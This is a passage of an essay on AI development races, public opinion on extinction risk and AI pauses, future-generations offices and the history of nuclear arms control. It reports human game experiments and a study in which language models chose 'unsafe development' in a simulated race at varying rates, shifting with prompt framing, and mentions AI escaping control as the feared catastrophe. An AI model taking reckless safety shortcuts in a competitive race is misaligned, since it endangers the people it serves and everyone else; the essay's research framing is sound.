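When the maximum risk is 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who had to pick one course for the whole race would want to match the rival, as in an assurance game. But players could change course during the race. Against a rival who always played safe, a player could win by half a step with a single unsafe move. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that move would carry only a 10% chance of a setback and earn the player about 99 points on average.

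The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, perhaps because a little cheating was attractive at either. Their choices in a separate gambling task predicted almost nothing about how they played.

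Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later and found more unsafe play (64%). That comparison is less reliable because about 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the players' backgrounds.

In one version of an analysis that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This finding is plausible, since people copy each other in many other repeated games. But the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

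The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern disappeared if the player had just made an unsafe move. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but only slight evidence that it starts with the player who is behind.

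This race also differs greatly from the one people fear, because the risk was private. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and did nothing to the loser, whereas an AI that escaped control could kill both companies' staff and everyone else. Shared danger might make players more careful, because restraint would protect both them and other people. It might also make them fatalistic, if they thought a reckless rival would cause the disaster anyway. The experiment cannot show which would happen.

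In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People's behaviour varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies.

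Describing the company's executive in the prompt as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is hard to know how well those models understood the game. For now, language models look like poor substitutes for people in such experiments. Their choices here are also weak evidence of how they would behave if a company let them make real decisions about safety.

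### From players to governments and firms

People who are generous with 50 cents may be less so with 50 billion dollars. Hauser and colleagues point to studies in which people behaved much the same in laboratories as online, though the laboratory stakes were about ten times as high. But that only raises the stakes from about one dollar to ten. Giving up a lead in AI could put a company out of business, and nobody can run an experiment with a comparable prize or disaster.

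Anonymity could bias the results in either direction. Most of these players could not threaten each other, earn a reputation or meet again, all of which help real governments to cooperate. Communication can also help a good deal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which a computer made three players pay the maximum in the early rounds and three pay nothing. Groups were much more likely to avoid disaster if they could later exchange non-binding pledges, because the players who had paid nothing, and so were richer, could show that they meant to make up the difference. But those players knew the threshold, and strangers in a laboratory have no history of war or espionage to overcome.

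Milinski told the news agency Inter Press Service that cooperation also falls as groups get larger. He said real climate negotiations are far more complicated than his game, in which the students understood the problem and had a clear goal.

Governments also act on behalf of other people. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) described an experiment that divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. When the members of a country elected a representative from among themselves, they tended to choose selfish players, and fairer representatives then paid more to make up the shortfall. Balmford and colleagues cite this line of work as a warning that some forms of democracy can reduce cooperation. The median vote worked so well partly because each person voted directly on the amount and was bound by the result.

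Countries have no vote that binds them all, and a state can usually refuse to join a treaty. Their position is therefore closer to the version of the experiment in which two of the five players could ignore the outcome of the vote. The experiments give more reason for hope within a country, where a law can bind every company. They suggest that a majority willing to make a modest sacrifice can protect the future if the rule covers everyone.

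In all these games, the players could also trust the experimenter about whether the danger was real, how much they could lose and, in the AI race, exactly what their rival had done in the last round. Outside the laboratory, AI companies keep much of their work secret, and many people in government and industry doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. This uncertainty probably makes cooperation harder than it was in the games, where even modest uncertainty about the threshold was enough to ruin it.

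The biggest difference may be who the players are. Hauser and colleagues recruited ordinary people from a broad pool, and about two-thirds of them cooperated. The people who run AI companies are a small group who chose to enter a race, often because they believed they should be the ones to win it. The share of cooperators among them could be much lower. In the experiment, without a binding rule, one defector in a group of five was often enough to leave later players with nothing.

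## Whether voters and governments act for future generations

Parfit expected few people to share his view that the last step to extinction matters most. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced his nuclear wars with catastrophes of no stated cause, and lowered the death toll of the lesser one from 99% of humanity to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Large majorities ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked those who gave this ranking whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction.

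Parfit was right about how most people would answer. Only 23% of the Britons and 19% of the Americans thought the final step to extinction was the greater one. Other participants were randomly assigned an altered version of the question.

| Version | Britain: final step is greater | United States: final step is greater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
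| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a utopian future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to neglect the future unless something prompts them to consider it. The zebra and sterility versions support the first claim because both make the human deaths less prominent, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

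The reminder is harder to interpret. It stated that humanity could have a long future if it survived and would have none if it died out, which may have raised a point participants had overlooked or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The utopian version also stated that humanity would fully recover from losing 80% of its people, which the plain question did not specify. Someone who doubts that civilisation would recover has a good reason to think the two catastrophes almost equally bad, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the happier future.

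The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected thought the final step was greater. So people who work on the subject seem to start from a judgement that about four-fifths of the public do not share, at least at first.

### A priority, but behind healthcare

Most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of people said so in two American samples and one Chinese sample, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons Americans rated most highly. That duty does not seem to come from a belief that more happy people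 would make the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about that belief, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Frick's idea that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake probably fits public opinion better than Bostrom's totals of possible future lives.

The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how researchers ask about it. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth, above transport and car crashes but below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It is easy to agree that preventing something so terrible should come first when no other issues are listed, but governments have to rank issues when they set budgets.

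The first group's answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but their median threshold for giving it top priority was a 30% chance. For 71% of them, the threshold was higher than their own estimate. Since 63% had agreed that it should be the top priority, at least a third of the group gave numbers that contradicted their stated view. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

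Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to think first about a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance that they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not lead them to give preventing extinction more priority over everyday issues. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change priorities either. Calculations like those of Shulman and Thornley may persuade officials but seem unlikely to persuade many voters. Coleman and colleagues admit that they did not examine closely whether people think relieving suffering now should come first. Many probably do, which could explain the results, and that view is morally defensible.

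### Polls on slowing AI

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

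People can dislike the pace of AI development without supporting a particular policy, but four other polls offered more definite choices. Three cover the United States: Verasight's poll, reported in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*; a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025); and a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, described in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The fourth, which Public First carried out for Politico, covers Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, and is reported in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

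| Poll | Choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger rules exist | 67% for, 16% against |
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams), September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator exists and ban superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Public First (Irtafax), September 2026, over 2,000 people per country | A pause because AI is already advanced enough, or more powerful AI for its large benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for carrying on |
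| Fox News (Balara), December 2025, registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% careful, 20% rapid |

Support for a pause was roughly 20 percentage points lower in the Public First poll, which gave people a reason to carry on as well as a reason to stop. The questions differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole gap. The Fox News question got the highest figure, but few people would oppose being "careful", and a company moving as fast as possible could still claim to be careful.

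Campaign groups have found similar majorities. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. International scientific organisations were among their top choices to decide how the technology develops. According to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults found that 60% favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans and 87% favoured making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Perrigo (2025) pointed out in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* that the British government wanted far weaker rules.

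CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, yet most also think their country must develop it faster than China does. The United States can do both only if China slows down too. An agreement between the two countries would therefore suit these respondents, but they would have to trust China to keep it. In the Public First poll, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

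The best evidence on international rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between two imaginary regulations at a time. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. The researchers varied these features independently so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

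Safety mattered most to participants, who chose a regulation about 56% of the time if it put safety first and 44% if it put innovation first. They also preferred international to national rules, but by only about 3 percentage points overall. Participants in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, while Chinese participants preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore missing in the two countries whose agreement would matter most, although a US president could negotiate without going against public opinion. The study asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about superintelligence. Support for international rules was strongest for war, which is the closest of the three to the danger discussed here.

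### What voters reward

People can tell a pollster that they want safety without giving up anything for it. Elections are a stricter test but an imprecise one, because voters in a presidential election, unlike the players in the resource experiments, don't decide a policy directly. Someone who cares about flood defences may choose a candidate for other reasons.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether American voters reward presidents for spending on natural disasters. They separated *relief*, such as payments to farmers who have lost their crops, from *preparedness*, such as flood protection and planning for earthquakes. They compared both kinds of spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the country's 3,141 counties. Their statistical model removed national swings and compared each county with itself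 over time, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not by itself create a link between spending and votes.

When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

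Yet preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. When the government spent 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Flood walls and similar projects keep working after that. Assuming that they lose 6% of their value each year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar saves about $15 in total. The statistical margin of error for this estimate runs from roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and additional projects would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

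The government spent more on what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. An extra dollar per person for preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and, by the same estimate, left the public about $4 billion better off.

The study found little sign that voters are "myopic" in the sense of forgetting quickly. Relief just before an election won no more votes than relief a year or two earlier. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the president could easily claim credit. Who got the money seemed to matter, because relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals and not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Hardly any preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether people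 would reward protection they received personally. People also notice a relief payment more easily than a flood that a levee has prevented.

These are correlations, and presidents don't distribute relief at random. Counties that had supported the president's party in the previous election received more of it. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past votes, but if presidents send more relief to places where their party is already gaining, the results could still overstate how much relief increases their party's vote.

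Voters' failure to reward preparedness is a bad sign for efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave no survivors to compensate and prevention is the only policy available. Passing a cost-benefit test is not enough, since preparedness won no votes even though its benefits were about fifteen times its cost. But it didn't clearly lose votes either. A leader can probably spend money on preventing a catastrophe without being punished by voters, but can't expect their thanks.

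Voters do sometimes support prevention after a vivid disaster. Experts had warned for years that the levees in California's Central Valley were weak. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, which most of the projects would not protect, 67% voted in favor. Healy and Malhotra add that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to heavy spending on airport security. A limited nuclear war, a terrible pandemic or a serious AI accident might similarly build support for preventing larger disasters. But the effect may fade, and it would be reckless to rely on a disaster that is frightening enough to change policy and small enough to survive.

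Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior*, which suggests that people oppose preparedness spending more because they lack information or hold misconceptions than because they lack experience with disasters. If so, informing people might build support for preparing for dangers nobody has experienced, though the lessons in Coleman's study failed, which is a reason for caution.

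### Offices for people who cannot vote

Several parliaments have tried to give future people some influence. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and the Knesset had to give him time to prepare his opinion, which in practice allowed him to delay legislation. Some members complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

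Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, take part in court cases and challenge official decisions. In 2012 a new constitution merged the country's ombudsmen into one office and made the ombudsman for future generations a deputy with much weaker powers. The role still has some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy had objected to the bill, but the country's president took it to the court, so it is hard to say how much the deputy's objection mattered.

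Finland took a gentler approach that has lasted longer. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members, all ordinary members of parliament, study new technologies and draft parliament's reply to a report on the long-term future that each government must produce. The committee does not normally handle bills, so it is hard to name a law it changed or blocked. Its defenders would say it changes how politicians think, which may be true but is almost impossible to measure.

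The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh government and dozens of other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent commissioner advises these bodies, and can review what they do and make recommendations. A body that receives a recommendation must take reasonable steps to follow it or publish its reasons for not doing so, but the commissioner can't overrule the body's decision.

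The best-known test of the Act came in 2019, when the Welsh government cancelled a £1.6 billion motorway around Newport that a planning inspector had supported. The commissioner had criticised the road, and her supporters often credit the Act for the cancellation. The first minister cited the road's cost and the damage to the environment, and he might have cancelled it without the Act. Families also used the Act in court to challenge the closure of a school in Neath Port Talbot, but the judge considered its duties too general and aspirational to support their case. Both the Act and the commissioner remain in place.

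Future Design is a Japanese method in which some participants speak for later generations, and it needs no permanent office. In the town of Yahaba, residents discussed the water supply and other local plans, some of them as people living in 2060. They supported raising water charges by about 6% to maintain the system. The groups could only advise the town, but the mayor adopted the method for wider planning in 2018. The residents would pay the higher charges themselves, but many would also still be alive when old pipes began to fail, so their support is clearer evidence of concern for the next few decades than for distant generations.

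At the United Nations, governments have mostly limited themselves to statements about future generations. They dropped a proposal for a High Commissioner for Future Generations before the 2012 Rio conference ended. In September 2024 they adopted the Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take account of later generations when making policy. The declaration is not legally binding and created no office to enforce it. Few, if any, national decisions appear to have changed because of it. The declaration took note of a proposal for a special envoy, and the General Assembly is due to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

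### Toothless or undemocratic

Some critics object that such bodies are too powerful, and others that they are too weak. The first objection is that an unelected official should not obstruct a parliament on behalf of people whose wishes nobody can know. Future residents of Newport, for example, might have been glad of the motorway. The usual reply is that elections already leave out many of the people a decision will affect, and that constitutions and courts also restrain majorities. None of these offices had a final veto, either. The second objection is that the parliaments that created them could ignore or abolish them, as Israel's did.

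The other objection, that the bodies are too weak to matter, is harder to answer. The two that could delay or challenge decisions lost their powers within a few years, while the Finnish and Welsh ones, which mainly advise, have survived. Four cases can't establish a rule, and Hungary's government reorganised all its ombudsmen at once, so this one may not have been the target. But politicians have a reason to weaken an office they find inconvenient, and future people can't vote to defend it. Advice can still help when a government is undecided, and a duty to publish reasons makes it more embarrassing to ignore the long term. An office that also helps living people, for example by keeping water bills down or air clean, may find more defenders.

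These bodies have also worked mainly on the environment, health and planning, and little on the technologies that could end humanity. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but its commission had no authority over defence. Britain has nuclear weapons too, but the Welsh commissioner has no say over them because the government in London controls defence policy.

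## The record of nuclear arms control

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to create an atomic energy commission and asked it how to remove atomic bombs from national arsenals. Rival governments have negotiated about nuclear weapons on and off ever since.

### The plan for international ownership

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. A panel led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, developed most of the ideas. Their report of March 1946 started from the fact that the mines, enrichment plants and reactors that supply nuclear power can also supply bombs, and that the two uses separate only at a late stage. If each country ran such plants under inspection, the inspectors would have to guess what each country intended.

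The panel therefore wanted an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear work and leave nations only safe activities, such as making medical isotopes. A national enrichment plant would itself break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would still need time to make bombs, which would give other governments warning.

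Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June 1946, added punishment for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreign surveyors early on. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: a ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months, and controls later. He also refused to give up the veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

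Historians disagree about whether a deal was ever possible. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) stresses how far Washington relied on an atomic monopoly that it expected to last for years. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. Acheson thought Baruch's language about punishment added nothing and would put the Russians off. On the other side, David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. It is hard to imagine Stalin letting a foreign body run his uranium mines. An agreement was already very unlikely, and Baruch's changes probably reduced the chances only slightly.

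### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Communication was dangerously slow. One long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in translation, and he broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

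The following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. It carried text instead of speech to give leaders time to think and to reduce mistakes in translation. The agreement needed no inspectors because neither side could gain by breaking it, and both used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The United States and Russia later added risk reduction centres that work around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, Washington used them on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

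A ban on nuclear tests was harder to achieve because each side could gain by cheating. Instruments at the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could check compliance from outside the others' territory by sampling the air for radioactive debris and, before long, by satellite.

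The parties kept to the treaty, and radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, dropped sharply. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, since the two superpowers went on to explode more than a thousand devices underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Most states have observed it anyway, and North Korea is the only one known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998.

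### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, was the main attempt to prevent that. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to pursue disarmament, the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

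For most members, this is closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. A country may not want a bomb but may fear being the only one in its region without one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to remove that fear through *safeguards*. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare the records with what they find. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, before anyone could build one.

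Iraq exposed the main weakness of this system. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, some of them in other buildings at the research centre the inspectors were visiting. The IAEA discovered the scale of this work only after the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that adopt it declare far more, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and test for traces of undeclared work.

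In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and found no such programme either. Verification, in which parties check each other's compliance, can build trust only if governments are willing to believe the results.

North Korea was caught breaking nuclear rules, but other countries failed to enforce them. The government told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times, and the government refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North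 Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries could impose sanctions, but a war might have destroyed Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs but dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and opened its production records to inspectors. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared, though the treaty is only part of the reason. American weapons protected allies such as Germany and Japan, and many other countries had neither the money nor a reason to build a bomb.

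### What the superpowers limited, and how they checked

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated limits on their own weapons from 1969.

| Agreement | Main limit | How the parties checked it | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both kept to it for some years |
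| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and data from missile tests | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

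In SALT I, negotiators limited missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s.

The INF Treaty went further because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had regarded as legalized spying. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty no longer gave either side the right to send inspectors to settle the matter.

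New START had the most refined system for counting warheads. An inspection of a missile base went roughly like this:

1. Every six months, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were. Each had its own identification number, and the owner reported movements between updates.
2. Inspectors flew in at short notice and named the base they wanted to visit only after they had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of it.
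3. At the base, the host stated how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
4. The inspectors picked a missile. The host opened its front end, with the warheads under covers to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them. They could use a radiation detector to check that an object the host called non-nuclear really was.
5. Both sides signed a report of what the inspectors had seen.

Inspectors did not need to see every missile. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. A visit that checked one at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and the ten visits a year that the treaty allowed to bases with deployed weapons would have a 65% chance. Few governments would accept those odds for a modest military gain. (Eight further visits a year covered weapons that were not deployed.)

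Follow-up agreements proved fragile. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin rejected President Obama's 2013 offer to negotiate a further one-third cut. Presidents Biden and Putin extended New START in 2021, two days before it was due to expire.

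### How far the arsenals have fallen

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. About 2,100 to 2,200 of these are on missiles at high alert.

Treaties account for only part of the fall. None of the agreements in the table required either side to dismantle the warheads it removed from its missiles. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without any treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War made both the treaties and these voluntary cuts possible, though inspections probably helped reductions continue when relations got worse.

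The total number of nuclear warheads still fell slightly in 2025, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling old weapons. The number in military stockpiles, which are available for use, rose, according to SIPRI.

| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
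| France | 290 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

A change of 131 is small, and some of it may reflect better information, since SIPRI revises its estimates each year. But SIPRI expects the total inventory to start rising too, as dismantlement slows and states deploy new weapons. China is expanding fastest and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. France ordered an increase in March 2026 and, like Britain, no longer publishes the size of its arsenal.

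### The end of New START

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one.

American officials complained mainly that the treaty left out Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons and did not include China. Both are real gaps, but China refuses to join talks "at this stage" and says the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. Insisting on a three-way treaty has so far produced no treaty of any kind. SIPRI points out that even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now.

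Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, continued to respect the limits. In February 2026, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep respecting them as long as the United States did.

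Conditional restraint of this kind can last in a repeated game if each side can see what the other is doing. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States has 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia has 2,604, so either country could load hundreds of them onto existing missiles before the other was sure it had done so. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began such a build-up.

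### The review conference and the summit in Shenzhen

NPT members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, but failed to agree on a final document for the third consecutive time. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the final impasse largely to one sentence, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA safeguards. The 2022 conference failed because of a dispute over a Ukrainian power station, and the 2015 conference because of one over a weapons-free zone in the Middle East.

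Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. The drafts support this criticism. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had already removed passages on no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons, although the American and Chinese presidents had endorsed human control in 2024. Even if states had agreed on the last draft, it would have required very little of the nuclear powers.

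The treaty remains in force whatever happens at its conferences, but the bargain behind it is damaged. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly because the others promised to disarm, and they can see no progress on that promise. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

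Nuclear testing has become an issue again. In October 2025, shortly after Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of delivery systems like Russia's. In February 2026 his officials accused China of nuclear testing, an allegation that the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* was meant to assess. The final NPT draft in May still described a return to testing by the three powers as a risk, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

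On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. The last of the four points in their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no limits, dates or means of verification. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports that the next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect talks soon.

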